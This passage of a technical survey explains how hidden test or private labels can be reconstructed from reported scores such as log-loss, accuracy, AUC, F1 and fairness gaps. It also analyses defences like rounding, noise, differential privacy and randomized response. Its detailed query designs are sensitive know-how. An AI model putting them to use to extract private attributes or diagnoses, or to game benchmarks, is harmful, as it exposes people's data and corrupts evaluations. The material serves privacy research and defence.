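Whitehill simulated this attack on 2,048 examples in three classes, of which 512 counted toward the score. He used batches of four and ran 100 simulations for each level of rounding. The medians come from the workshop version, in which Whitehill gives fuller results:

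| Decimals in the score | Mean label accuracy | Median label accuracy | Median error in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 39.5% | 1,182 |
| 2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 1,126 |
| 3 | 59.4% | 59.7% | 1,446 |
| 4 | 78.7% | 80.4% | 3 |
| 5 | 93.6% | 100% | 0 |

Guessing would get about 33 percent of the labels right. With scores rounded to five decimals, at least half of the simulations recovered every label, and a minority of poor runs lowered the mean accuracy to 93.6 percent. The attack also beat guessing when the estimate of s was badly wrong. Within each level of rounding, the error in s correlated only weakly with label accuracy, averaging −0.107.

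The large errors in s at one to three decimals are partly due to the probe. Whitehill used random probabilities in the first two steps, and a moderate probability barely changes the score. If the correct class has a probability of one half, the loss changes by only 0.0008, which is hard to detect when the score is rounded to three decimals. More extreme probabilities would have given a better estimate of s.

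Hiding the subset slows the attack. The attacker has to probe all 2,048 examples to learn 512 labels, which takes 512 batches of four, or more than 100 days at five submissions a day. In Whitehill's version, the leaderboard score also doesn't improve during the attack, because all examples outside the current batch stay neutral until the end.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest scoring a random subset of unknown size as a defense, arguing that the attacker then cannot bound the loss. In Whitehill's simulation, this was not enough when the subset was fixed and the score had four or five decimals. If the host drew a new subset for every query, the attacker could not combine the scores in this way, and the differences between subsets would act as random noise.

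### Rounded accuracy

If the accuracy is rounded in steps smaller than 1/n, the attacker can still recover the exact number of matches, so all the coin-weighing designs work as before. For 4,000 examples, 1/n is 0.00025, so four decimals are enough but three are not. For 50,000 examples, the attacker needs five decimals.

Coarser rounding raises the lower bound on the number of queries much more for fixed queries than for adaptive ones. Suppose an interface rounds the accuracy on 4,000 binary labels to a whole percent, so that each step covers 40 matches. Each of the 101 possible scores can still carry up to 6.66 bits, so the counting limit for adaptive queries rises only from 335 to 601. But the number of matches for any fixed list is usually within about 32 of 2,000, so nearly all replies would be 49, 50 or 51 percent, and a reply would carry only about 1.8 bits on average. A fixed set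 would therefore need at least about 2,200 queries to recover every label, compared with 569 when the accuracy is exact.

An adaptive attacker can work at a rounding edge, where a single match changes the reported score. Suppose the interface rounds an accuracy of 0.505 up to 51 percent. With 4,000 labels, a list with 2,020 matches scores 51 percent, while one with 2,019 scores 50. Starting from the list with 2,020 matches, the attacker can learn a label by flipping the prediction for it. The score drops to 50 percent if the old prediction was right and stays at 51 if it was wrong, since the list then has 2,021 matches.

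The attacker can easily reach an edge by using labels they already know. Each known label they deliberately answer wrongly removes exactly one match. Since the edges are 40 matches apart, 40 known labels are enough to reach one from any starting point. The attacker can find the right number of deliberate mistakes with a binary search, which takes about six queries.

An attacker who knows no labels can start with two random lists of predictions that have different rounded scores. If the attacker changes the first list into the second, one prediction at a time, the score must cross a rounding edge. The lists differ in about 2,000 places, so binary search finds the crossing in about 11 queries. Each label then takes one query, for a total of roughly 4,000, compared with 852 for Lindström's design when accuracy is reported exactly. With more than two classes, the attacker starts just below an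 edge and tries different classes for an example until the score rises.

Rounding scores to a whole percent also does not stop the voting attack, because rounding changes each score by at most 0.005, and the attack on 4,000 labels still works with errors of up to about 0.016.

Researchers have exploited rounding in a real system, though to learn who belonged to a group rather than to recover test labels. In *Privacy Risks with Facebook’s PII-based Targeting*, Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues studied a tool that let advertisers upload contact details and see roughly how many active users matched. Facebook rounded these counts to multiples of 10 up to 1,000 and to larger multiples above that. The researchers uploaded lists of public voter records, adding one record each time, until they found a list where one more match would change the rounded count. Adding a person's email address to that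 list then showed whether the person was an active user.

They used the same idea to find out who had visited a website. Facebook let site owners build an audience of their visitors, and the researchers combined this audience with voter records until its reported size had only just reached a new step. They then excluded one person. If the reported size fell, that person had visited the site. In a test with 40 volunteers, half of whom had visited, the method correctly classified all 20 non-visitors and 18 of the 20 visitors. The two it missed used browser extensions that blocked Facebook's tracking, so they were never added to the audience.

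This worked because Facebook's rounding was consistent. When Venkatadri and colleagues requested the size of the same audience 1,000 times in a row, they got the same number every time. Facebook changed the system after they reported the problem.

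## Labels from AUC, F1 and other whole-set scores

AUC and F1 cannot be written as averages of one term per example, as accuracy and log-loss can. With AUC, moving one prediction can affect that example's comparison with every example of the other class. F1 is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the whole submission. With suitable submissions, an attacker can still use either score to find how many positives a chosen group contains, and then apply the same query designs as for accuracy.

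### What a single AUC reveals

If T of the n examples are positive, there are T·(n − T) pairs of one positive and one negative. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the positive has the higher prediction, with each tie counted as half. It depends only on the order of the predictions. If every example belongs to the same class, there are no pairs and the AUC is undefined.

In his 2015 paper, Whitehill starts with four examples and the predictions 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the interface returns an AUC of 0.75, the labels must be 1, 0, 1, 0. With one positive or three, there would be three positive-negative pairs, and the AUC would be a multiple of 1/3. So there must be two positives and four pairs, one of them in the wrong order. From the lowest prediction to the highest, only the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 have exactly one misranked pair. An AUC of 1 would leave three possible labelings, because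 the attacker would know that all the negatives rank below all the positives, but not how many there are of each.

An attacker can rarely recover every label in a larger test set this way, but a very high AUC can make some labels certain. In Whitehill's example, the attacker knows that the test set has 45 negatives and 55 positives. If the AUC is 0.985, the 7 lowest-ranked examples must be negative and the 17 highest-ranked must be positive. There are 2,475 positive-negative pairs, so an AUC of 0.985 means that about 37 are misranked. A positive among the lowest seven would have at least 39 negatives ranked above it, which would exceed that total.

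Whitehill's general bound is slightly conservative. A positive in the eighth-lowest place would have at least 38 negatives above it, so with exactly 37 misranked pairs the lowest 8 and highest 18 labels are certain. But if the interface rounds to three decimals, a score of 0.985 could also mean 38 misranked pairs, and then only the lowest 7 and highest 17 are certain. With n examples, T of them positive, and d misranked pairs, the lowest n − T − d and the highest T − d labels are certain.

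This attack needs a better ranking as the test set grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. With 4,000 examples, half of them positive, there are four million pairs. The attack can determine a label with certainty only if fewer than 2,000 of those pairs are misranked, which requires an AUC above 0.9995. Whitehill suggests that several contestants with high scores and different rankings could pool the labels each has learned.

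### Counting the labelings that fit

For a ranking of n examples without ties, T of them positive, each labeling can be described by listing how many negatives rank above each positive. These counts never increase as one moves up the ranking, and they add up to d, the number of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. Each labeling produces a different list, so the number of labelings that fit a given AUC is the number of ways to write d as a sum of at most T positive whole numbers, ignoring order, with none larger than n − T. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-Truth Labelings?* (Whitehill, 2019) gives an algorithm that counts these labelings and can also list them.

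The test with 45 negatives and 55 positives has about 6 × 10²⁸ possible labelings before the query. The number 37 can be written as a sum in 21,637 ways, so only 21,637 labelings remain after the query.

An attacker who cannot be certain of any label can still use the labelings that fit the score to improve a model's guesses. Suppose the AUC in the four-example test is 0.5. Only the labelings 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 fit. If the predictions are a model's probabilities, the first labeling had a probability of 0.072 before the query and the second 0.018. The first is therefore four times as likely as the second, so its probability is now 80 percent. The probability that the fourth example is positive rises from the model's 40 percent to 80 percent.

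Whitehill's 2015 paper tests this update on simulated sets of 16 examples, which are small enough for a program to check all 65,536 labelings. The attacker trains a logistic regression, submits its predictions, updates them using the AUC and submits the new ones. The second score was usually a little higher than the first, averaged over 50 runs for each combination of training-set size and number of features. The gain was largest when the first score was close to 0.5. The attacker did not need to know the class sizes.

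Checking every labeling is impossible on a test of realistic size, and Whitehill proved that the number of labelings that fit a fixed AUC c, strictly between 0 and 1, grows exponentially. If n is a multiple of 4 and c is a multiple of 4/n, at least

(2 − 2·|c − ½|)^(n/4)

labelings fit. For 4,000 examples and an AUC of 0.75, that is 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶.

For an AUC of 0.75, the proof constructs labelings with 1,000 negatives at the bottom of the ranking and a band of 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above them. Every positive ranks above the bottom negatives, which gives two million correct pairs. The labels in the band are symmetric about its middle, so exactly half of its two million positive-negative pairs are correct. In total, three million of the four million pairs are correct. Any other symmetric arrangement of the band gives the same AUC, and there are exponentially many.

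On smaller tests, the number of labelings that fit an AUC can fall as the test grows. An AUC of exactly 1387/1440 requires the number of positive-negative pairs to be a multiple of 1,440. On 76 examples, the classes must then have 36 and 40 members, and 657,488 labelings fit. On 106 examples, the classes must have 16 and 90 members, and only 468,686 labelings fit, because fewer labelings are possible when one class is small. Whitehill found this kind of decrease in his counts, up to a size that depends on the test. The example also shows that an exact AUC can reveal the class sizes.

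One AUC query is not enough to learn every label unless the test set is tiny, which answers a question Aggarwal and colleagues asked in 2020. Across all class sizes, and with ties allowed, n examples have at most (n³ − n)/3 + n − 1 different AUC values. For seven or more examples, this is fewer than the number of labelings with both classes present. For 4,000 examples, the maximum is about 2 × 10¹⁰ values, so a single AUC carries at most about 34 bits.

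The exponential growth limits what an attacker can learn from one score, but not from a series of queries. A single accuracy of 50 percent on 4,000 labels also fits an enormous number of answer keys, yet 852 well-chosen accuracy queries narrow them to one. Whitehill noted in 2015 that attacks with several AUC queries were conceivable.

### Turning AUC into a count

The following series of queries is a derivation from the definition of AUC, not a published attack. The attacker picks a group S of b examples, predicts 1 for each of them and 0 for all the others. Let h be the number of positives in S. A pair is correct if its positive is in S and its negative is outside, wrong if it is the other way round, and tied if both are on the same side. Adding these up gives

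AUC = ½ · (1 + h/T − (b − h)/(n − T)).

The two fractions are the share of all positives that are in S and the share of all negatives that are in S.

The attacker first raises a single example. The AUC is then ½ + 1/(2T) if the example is positive and ½ − 1/(2(n − T)) if it is negative. This one query therefore reveals the example's label and the size of its class, and subtracting that size from n gives the size of the other class. The only unknown left in the formula is then h, so every later query is a count query.

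Take ten examples. Raising the first gives an AUC of 0.625, so it is positive and 1/(2T) = 0.125, which means there are four positives and six negatives. Raising examples 2, 3 and 4 together then gives 0.6667. Solving for h,

h = (2 · 0.6667 − 1 + 3/6) · (4 · 6)/10 = 2,

so two of the three are positive.

Recovering 4,000 labels with Lindström's coin-weighing design takes 851 exact AUC queries. That is one fewer than with accuracy, because the query that reveals T also reveals a label.

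Finding T takes more precision than finding the counts. On a test with 2,000 positives among 4,000 examples, raising one positive gives an AUC of 0.50025. If the interface reports five decimals, that AUC fits any T from 1,961 to 2,040. The attacker can still tell whether a raised example is positive, because the AUC is above ½ if it is and below ½ if it isn't. After about 200 of these queries, the attacker knows about 100 positives. Raising 100 known positives at once gives an AUC of ½ + 100/(2T), which determines T exactly at five decimals.

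If the interface scores only a hidden part of the test set, an attacker can find the scored examples by raising one prediction at a time above the rest, which are all tied. The AUC stays at exactly ½ if the raised example is unscored and changes if it is scored. Once the attacker has found one scored positive and one scored negative, their AUCs reveal how many examples of each class are in the scored part.

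An AUC can carry more information than count queries use. Once T is known, the AUC gives the sum of the positives' ranks, so the attacker can give different examples different weights, as with log-loss. If the attacker ranks three examples in strict order above the rest and leaves the others tied, all eight labelings of the three produce different scores on any test set with at least five examples. An attacker who already knows some labels can place those examples between the probed ones to widen the gaps. For 4,000 examples with 2,000 positives, the counting limit is 175 queries, about half the limit for accuracy.

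### When the interface refuses or breaks ties

An interface may require every prediction to be different. The attacker can then compare two strict rankings. If S moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top and nothing else changes, the AUC changes by

h/T − (b − h)/(n − T),

which is twice the shift that the tied submission produces. Each count now takes two queries instead of one.

When testing one example at a time, the attacker can use each ranking twice. After the first submission, the attacker moves the lowest-ranked example to the top and submits again. A rise of 1/T means the example is positive, and a fall of 1/(n − T) means it is negative. The attacker then repeats this with each next-lowest example. After n submissions, the attacker knows n − 1 labels and can work out the last from the class sizes.

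The method in Whitehill's 2019 paper also recovers every label with certainty, using pairs of queries to rule out possible labelings. Aggarwal and colleagues say it needs at most 2n queries for n labels. For 4,000 labels, that is up to 8,000 queries, compared with 4,000 for the moving method and 851 for count queries with ties.

Some interfaces accept ties but break them, for instance by the order of rows in the file. If the attacker knows the rule, a tied submission is equivalent to a known strict ranking. If the interface breaks ties at random, tied submissions get noisy scores, which the attacker can avoid by submitting strict rankings.

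### The same attack on a fairness metric

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes an attack on a different score that uses almost the same mathematics. In its example, a lender's model developers may not see applicants' race or gender, but a separate compliance team holds those attributes and tells the developers how biased each model is. One common measure of bias is the statistical parity gap, the share of the advantaged group that a model accepts minus the share of the disadvantaged group that it accepts. If the model accepts exactly the people in S, and the hidden label is membership of the advantaged group, the gap equals 2·AUC − 1 for the submission that raises S.

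A model that accepts only one person therefore reveals that person's group and the sizes of both groups. Such a model would look odd, so Hamman and colleagues also describe a version that starts from an ordinary trained model. The developers query it, reverse its decision on one person and query it again. The direction of the reversal and the resulting rise or fall in the gap together show which group the person is in. Repeating this for n − 1 people reveals everyone's group. Hamman and colleagues warn that calculating a group's size from its reciprocal can introduce numerical errors when the groups are large and nearly equal. Finding T from a rounded AUC has the same problem.

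The developers need far fewer queries when one group is much smaller than the other. For each query, they add a little fresh random noise to every output of the trained model. Each reply is then a weighted sum over the members of the smaller group, plus an amount that the developers can calculate. They use linear programming to look for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, a method called compressed sensing. For a small group of size d, this takes on the order of d·log(n/d) queries. The halving search for rare positives needs a similar number, but its queries depend on earlier counts, whereas here the developers can prepare all the noisy models in advance. Hamman and colleagues demonstrated the attack on 100 people from the Adult census dataset, using models with an average accuracy of 86 percent.

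Reporting only the size of the gap, without its sign, gives limited protection. The developers can still sort everyone into two groups with n queries. They cannot always tell which group is which, but they can if they learn one person's group from another source. Another measure, the equal opportunity gap, compares acceptance only among people whose correct outcome is positive, so the developers learn nothing from it about anyone else.

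### F1, Matthews correlation and kappa

F1 combines precision, the share of predicted positives that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the submission finds. If the attacker predicts positive for the b examples in S and negative for the rest,

F1 = 2h/(b + T).

If a test has n examples, T of them positive, then predicting positive for every example gives an F1 score of 2T/(n + T), so T = n · F1/(2 − F1). Once T is known, predicting positive for only b examples gives the number of positives among them, h = F1 · (b + T)/2. On the test with ten examples, the all-positive submission scores 8/14, or 0.571, so T = 4. Predicting positive for only the first four examples scores 0.75, so that group contains 0.75 · (4 + 4)/2 = 3 positives.

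The Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa both measure agreement between predictions and labels beyond what chance would produce. For a chosen group S, both depend on

D = n·h − b·T,

which is zero when S has the same proportion of positives as the whole test. AUC depends on D too. Published multi-query attacks on F1, Matthews correlation and kappa are hard to find, but the formulas follow from the definitions. The table compares how far one more positive in S moves each score when S contains 2,000 of 4,000 examples:

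| Score | Value for group S | Change with 2,000 positives in the test | Change with 40 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (2h + n − T − b)/n | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| AUC | ½ + D/(2T(n − T)) | 0.0005 | 0.0126 |
| F1 | 2h/(b + T) | 0.0005 | 0.00098 |
| Matthews correlation | D/√(b(n − b)T(n − T)) | 0.001 | 0.0050 |
| Kappa | 2D/(b(n − T) + (n − b)T) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Once the attacker knows T, four decimals of any of these scores are enough to get an exact count. With 40 positives, two decimals of AUC are enough. Hosts often prefer AUC to accuracy when positives are rare, but on this test, switching to AUC makes each positive 25 times easier to detect.

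The size of the group matters as well. On the balanced test, predicting positive for a single example gives a Matthews correlation of 0.016 if the example is positive and −0.016 if it is not. Two decimals are therefore enough to reveal its label, while AUC needs four. The all-positive submission doesn't reveal T through the Matthews correlation, which is undefined, or kappa, which is zero whatever T is. The attacker can find T from the single-example query instead. If that example is positive, the square of the Matthews correlation is (n − T)/((n − 1)T).

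Aggarwal and colleagues also asked whether precision and recall leak labels. Precision is h/b, so multiplying it by b gives h without knowing T. Recall is h/T, which is harder to start from because predicting positive for every example always gives 1, whatever T is. The attacker can find a single positive by repeatedly halving the examples and keeping a half with nonzero recall, which takes about twelve queries on a test set of 4,000. Predicting positive for that example alone then gives a recall of 1/T, which reveals T.

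Search and recommendation systems use scores that depend on the top of a ranking. Precision among the first b results is a count query on those results. Discounted cumulative gain adds 1/log₂(1 + r) for each relevant result at place r, and its usual normalized version divides this total by the highest possible total. When each result is either relevant or not, that highest total depends only on T. With T known, the score is again a weighted sum of the hidden labels, but the weights are fixed and the attacker can choose only which example gets each one.

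An interface that returns two scores for each submission can reveal more than either score alone. Aggarwal and colleagues give a case with three examples and the predictions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Log-loss is the same for the labels 0, 0, 0 as for 0, 1, 1, and the same for 1, 0, 0 as for 1, 1, 1. AUC distinguishes the labelings within each pair because it is undefined when all three labels are the same. Together, the two scores identify all eight labelings, even with two significant digits.

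### ROC curves

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how a classifier performs at every threshold. As the threshold drops from above every prediction, passing one example at a time, the curve goes up by 1/T for each positive example and right by 1/(n − T) for each negative one. In the four-example test with an AUC of 0.75, the curve goes up, right, up and right, so the labels from the highest prediction to the lowest are positive, negative, positive and negative.

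An attacker who submits a strict ranking and gets back the full curve can read every label from a single query. An interface that reports only the AUC reveals much less, because the area reduces all the curve's steps to one number.

Earlier work on ROC curves considered a different attacker, who sees a published curve and already knows most of the data behind it. Matthews and Harel (2013), in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues*, raised the problem because funders often require researchers to share data while protecting the people in it. In their simulation with 100 records, as Whitehill describes it, the attacker knew 90 percent of the labels and recovered the rest with high accuracy by searching randomly for labels consistent with the curve. Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, describe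 the extreme case, in which the attacker knows everything except one label and tries both values to see which one reproduces the curve. They propose releasing a noisy curve instead.

*Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves* (Matthews and Harel, 2015) considers curves published only as images. The resolution of the image acts like rounding. On a plot 500 pixels high, the curve for a test set with 2,000 positives has four upward steps per pixel, so a reader cannot make out the individual labels.

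## Noise, differential privacy and private training labels

Rounding and clipping follow fixed rules, which an attacker can learn and work around. A host can also add random noise to each score. How well this protects the labels depends on how large the noise is compared with a single label's effect on the score, and on how many queries the host allows. When the labels are private facts about people, the host can add noise to the labels themselves before scoring anything.

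### Log-loss scores with bounded noise

Suppose every reported score is within τ of the true one, and the attacker knows τ but nothing else about the noise. To recover the labels with certainty from one query, the attacker needs a submission for which any two different labelings have true scores more than 2τ apart. If two scores were 2τ apart or less, the interface could return the value halfway between them, which would fit both labelings.

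Log-loss allows the attacker to widen the gaps by making the predictions more extreme. In their 2021 paper on log-loss, Aggarwal and colleagues scale up the powers-of-two attack by giving example i odds of

3^(2^i · nτ).

The weights are then 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplied by nτ · ln 3. Different labelings have scores at least 2τ · ln 3 apart, or about 2.2τ.

With three examples and τ = 0.1, the attacker submits probabilities of 0.659, 0.789 and 0.933, which give weights of 0.659, 1.318 and 2.637. If examples 1 and 3 are positive, the true loss is 0.681, but the interface might report 0.77. If every label were 0, the losses would sum to 5.337. Subtracting 3 · 0.77 from that leaves 3.027, which is 4.59 times the smallest weight. This rounds to 5 = 1 + 4, so examples 1 and 3 are positive. The noise can shift the result by at most 0.46 before rounding, so rounding always gives the right answer.

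Aggarwal and colleagues instead decode by comparing the reply with the scores of all 2ⁿ labelings, so they describe the attack as taking exponential time. Rounding avoids that search, but the query still needs enormous odds. According to one of their theorems, the largest odds in any single query that tolerates noise τ must grow at least in proportion to e^(2ⁿ · nτ). Their proof relies on a bound on distinct subset sums that they attribute to Euler, but the bound was a conjecture of Erdős. The earlier counting argument for subset sums does not need the conjecture and gives a slightly weaker result. If the totals are more than 2nτ apart, the largest weight must exceed 2τ · (2ⁿ − 1). By this bound, the largest odds for 20 labels and τ = 0.01 would have more than 9,000 digits.

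In double-precision simulations, a single query recovered every label in sets of up to 12 examples with noise of 0.01, 8 with noise of 0.1 and 6 with noise of 1, which is about the size of the loss itself. For the 12-label set, the formula gives odds of about 10²³⁴ to 1. A thirteenth label would need odds of 10⁵⁰⁸, which exceeds the double-precision limit of about 10³⁰⁸.

For larger sets, Aggarwal and colleagues probe a few labels at a time and keep the rest neutral. With φ-bit arithmetic, the number of labels per query is the smaller of log₂(n), rounded up, and

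log₂((φ − 8)/(nτ · ln 2)),

rounded down. The first limit keeps the search over labelings manageable, and the second reflects the available precision. The total number of queries is on the order of n/log(n) + n/log(φ/(nτ)). In their simulations, this version recovered every label at all three noise levels.

When the noise has no fixed bound, the attack still works if the attacker picks a value of τ that the noise rarely exceeds and accepts a small chance of failure. If the error is proportional to the score, the method recovers one label per query when the error is at most an eighth of the score, and one more label each time that limit is halved.

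### Why clipping limits the noise an attacker can overcome

In their paper on noisy losses, Aggarwal and colleagues extend the approach to other losses and conclude that a single query succeeds "even for arbitrary noise levels". They add that limited precision can make this impractical. Clipping restricts the approach more than limited precision does.

Even an attacker who probes one label per query needs odds above e^(2nτ). For 4,000 labels and τ = 0.01, the odds must exceed e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, but an interface that clips probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵ limits them to about 10¹⁵.

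With this clipping, changing one hidden label moves the log-loss by at most 34.5/n, whatever the attacker submits. If τ is above about 17/n, the noise can make every reply identical for two answer keys that differ in one label, so no number of queries can guarantee exact recovery. This threshold for τ is 0.034 for the 512 images in Whitehill's contest, 0.0043 for 4,000 examples and 0.00035 for 50,000.

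The table compares the formula for 64-bit arithmetic with what clipping at 10⁻¹⁵ allows on a test with 4,000 binary labels. The last two columns assume weights that are powers of two:

| Noise bound τ | Labels per query, no clipping | Labels per query, clipped | Queries needed, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 9 | 445 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 6 | 667 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 3 | 1,334 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | exact recovery not guaranteed |

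Raising the clipping limit to 1 percent lowers the noise an attacker can overcome to about 2.3/n, or 0.0006 for 4,000 examples. A host that clips more strongly can therefore add much less noise for the same protection.

Under squared error, with predictions between 0 and 1, one binary label changes the score by at most 1/n, so noise above 1/(2n) rules out guaranteed recovery even without clipping. Accuracy has the same limit. Aggarwal and colleagues prove their squared-error result only for scores without noise. Itakura–Saito loss allows recovery under far more noise because its terms grow much faster. Using this loss, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 2,201 Titanic labels in about 1,100 queries despite noise of up to 1. A gap of 2nτ = 4,402 between the two possible loss terms for one example requires a predicted probability of only about 0.9998, which ordinary clipping would not change.

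These limits assume that the noise can take any value within its bound. Rounding accuracy to a whole percent causes errors of up to 0.005, far more than 1/(2n) on a test of 4,000 examples, yet an attacker can still recover every label by submitting predictions whose accuracy is at a rounding boundary. This attack requires knowing the exact rounding rule. Random noise is vulnerable for a different reason, as it tends to cancel out over many queries.

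### Averaging out fresh noise

Suppose the interface reports accuracy on 4,000 binary labels and adds fresh noise to each reply, with a standard deviation of 0.001, or four matches. The average of 1,000 replies to the same submission has a standard deviation of 0.13 matches, so rounding it almost always gives the exact count. Doing this for each of the 852 queries in Lindström's design would take 852,000 submissions.

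The attacker can use queries far more efficiently by never repeating one. A standard weighing design uses 4,096 different lists, in which each example is predicted positive half the time and any two examples get the same prediction in exactly half of the lists. To find an example's label, the attacker adds the match counts of the lists that predicted it positive and subtracts the counts of the others, which cancels the effects of all the other labels. A positive label contributes +2,048 to the result and a negative one −2,048, while the noise in the result has a standard deviation 64 times that of a single reply.

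| Standard deviation of the noise | In matches | Labels right after 4,096 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.002 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 0.008 | 32 | 84% |
| 0.025 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 53% |

With noise of four matches, this design recovers every label using less than a hundredth of the submissions that repetition needs. Larger noise slows recovery, but submitting the whole set r times has the same effect as dividing the noise by √r.

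An interface can stop simple averaging by storing each reply and returning it whenever someone submits the same list again, so the attacker gets the same error every time. Facebook's audience tool gave consistent replies of this kind. The design with 4,096 lists still works, because the lists are all different and each gets its own noise. An attacker can also get another reading of the same count by changing one prediction whose label is already known and correcting for its effect.

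### Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem

The weighing design relies on noise that is independent from one query to the next. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that an attacker doesn't need this assumption. They considered a database of n secret bits that answers count queries with errors that can follow any pattern, as long as each stays within a fixed bound. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain two versions of the result.

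In the first version, the attacker asks for the count in every possible subset, which takes 2ⁿ queries, and picks any set of labels that fits all the replies. If each reply is off by at most αn, at most 4αn of these labels are wrong. So with errors of up to 5 percent of n, the attacker recovers at least 80 percent of the labels.

For the proof, suppose a guess has more than 4αn mistakes. Then either more than 2αn of them are positives guessed as negative, or more than 2αn are negatives guessed as positive. The attacker has queried the subset containing exactly the mistakes of that type, and on it the counts from the guess and the true labels differ by more than 2αn. The two counts cannot both be within αn of the reply, so the guess doesn't fit.

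This version is impractical because it needs too many queries. The second version uses a number of random queries proportional to n. The attacker treats each label as a number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming to find values that fit the replies, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. The attack gets at most on the order of (αn)² labels wrong, so halving the error in the replies cuts that bound to a quarter. It recovers most labels if the errors in the replies are well below √n.

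For 4,000 labels, √n is about 63 examples, or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. The weighing design and Blum and Hardt's voting attack become unreliable at a similar noise level. All three depend on how much the counts for random lists vary by chance, which is also on the order of √n.

The attacks can also work when some replies have large errors. According to Cohen and colleagues, efficient reconstruction is possible if at least 75 percent of the replies have only small errors. With unlimited computation, 51 percent is enough.

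Errors above √n do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a host that answers every query from the same random half of the records and scales the result up to the full dataset. The sampling error is of order √(n · log k) for k queries, and no attacker can reliably recover much more than 75 percent of evenly split labels, because half of them never affect a reply. But the replies can still reveal every label in the chosen half.

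Reconstruction also works on real databases. Some of the same researchers successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical queries without revealing individual records. They also report that the US Census Bureau ran a much larger reconstruction in 2018, and that this led the bureau to adopt differential privacy for products based on the 2020 census.

### Differentially private scores

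Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an interface releases. Label differential privacy applies this limit to labels alone. For any two datasets that differ in one label, the probability of any given set of outputs may differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Some versions also allow a small additional difference, δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection, since the factor is 2.72 when ε = 1 and 1.11 when ε = 0.1.

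A common way to meet this definition is to add noise to the score from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The noise must have a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one label can change the score. For accuracy on n examples, Δ = 1/n. With 4,000 examples and ε = 1, the scale is 0.00025, which is the change in accuracy from one more correct prediction.

For log-loss, the scale depends on clipping. Without clipping, one label can change the loss by any amount, so no finite amount of Laplace noise is enough. Clipping at 10⁻¹⁵ gives Δ = 34.5/n and a scale of 0.0086 on the same test. Clipping at 1 percent reduces the scale to 0.0011.

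The ε values of successive queries add up under the basic composition rule, so a host that answers 100 queries with a total ε of 1 can allow only 0.01 for each. The noise in accuracy then has a scale of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. For log-loss clipped at 10⁻¹⁵, the scale is 0.86, which is more than the loss of a model that guesses ½ every time. If the host accepts a small δ, the required noise grows only roughly as the square root of the number of queries, under a more advanced composition rule. Even then, a leaderboard that accepts thousands of submissions needs either a lot of noise or a very large test set.

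### Randomized response

The host can avoid this growing problem by adding noise to the labels once and then scoring every submission against the noisy labels. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest this defense against their own attacks in their paper on log-loss. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method, called randomized response, in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions.

With c classes, randomized response keeps each true label with probability

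e^ε/(e^ε + c − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels at random. The true label is then e^ε times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses this rule in a production system that measures fairness.

Suppose ε = 1 and there are two classes. The host then keeps each label with probability 0.731 and flips it otherwise. An attacker can still use any of the methods above to recover all the noisy labels, perhaps with a single log-loss query, but only about 73 percent of them will match the true labels. Further queries reveal nothing more, because every score depends on the same noisy labels.

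For a rare condition, a recovered label says even less about the person. If 1 percent of people have a disease, someone whose noisy label is positive has it with probability

(0.01 · 0.731)/(0.01 · 0.731 + 0.99 · 0.269) = 0.027.

The attacker's estimate rises from 1 percent to 2.7 percent. Most of the positive labels belong to healthy people whose label the host flipped.

The host can correct the scores for the flipped labels. If p is the probability of keeping a label and a is the accuracy on the noisy labels, the corrected accuracy is

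(a − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

With ε = 1, a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores about 0.685 on the noisy labels, which the formula converts back to 0.90. The correction also magnifies the random error caused by flipping. For 4,000 binary labels, that error is:

| ε | True labels kept, two classes | True labels kept, ten classes | Standard error of corrected accuracy, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
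| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 15.8 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 0.2 points |

A competition with closely matched entries would need a high ε or a much larger test set. However, if two models make mostly the same predictions, comparing them is more accurate than this table suggests, because flipped labels affect both models equally wherever they agree.

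With ten classes and ε = 1, standard randomized response leaves fewer than a quarter of the labels correct, so researchers have tried to use prior knowledge of the labels. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) describes a general scheme that includes several earlier ones as special cases. On two versions of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with unequal class sizes, the scheme gave a better balance between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class when ε was at most 3. For ε of 4 or more, it reduced to standard randomized response.

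Other recent work adapts label privacy to different kinds of data. *RPWithPrior* (2026) handles numerical targets. It uses an estimate of their distribution to choose an interval, then draws a random response from that interval. *GOPHER* (2025) randomizes the traits recorded in genome-wide association studies, which look for links between genetic variants and traits such as diseases.

### Labels used to train a model

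Score-based attacks work the same way on training labels as on test labels. If a hospital keeps its patients' diagnoses private but reports the log-loss of any predictions that an outside developer submits, the developer can use the prime-number attack to recover the diagnoses, whether or not anyone has trained a model on them.

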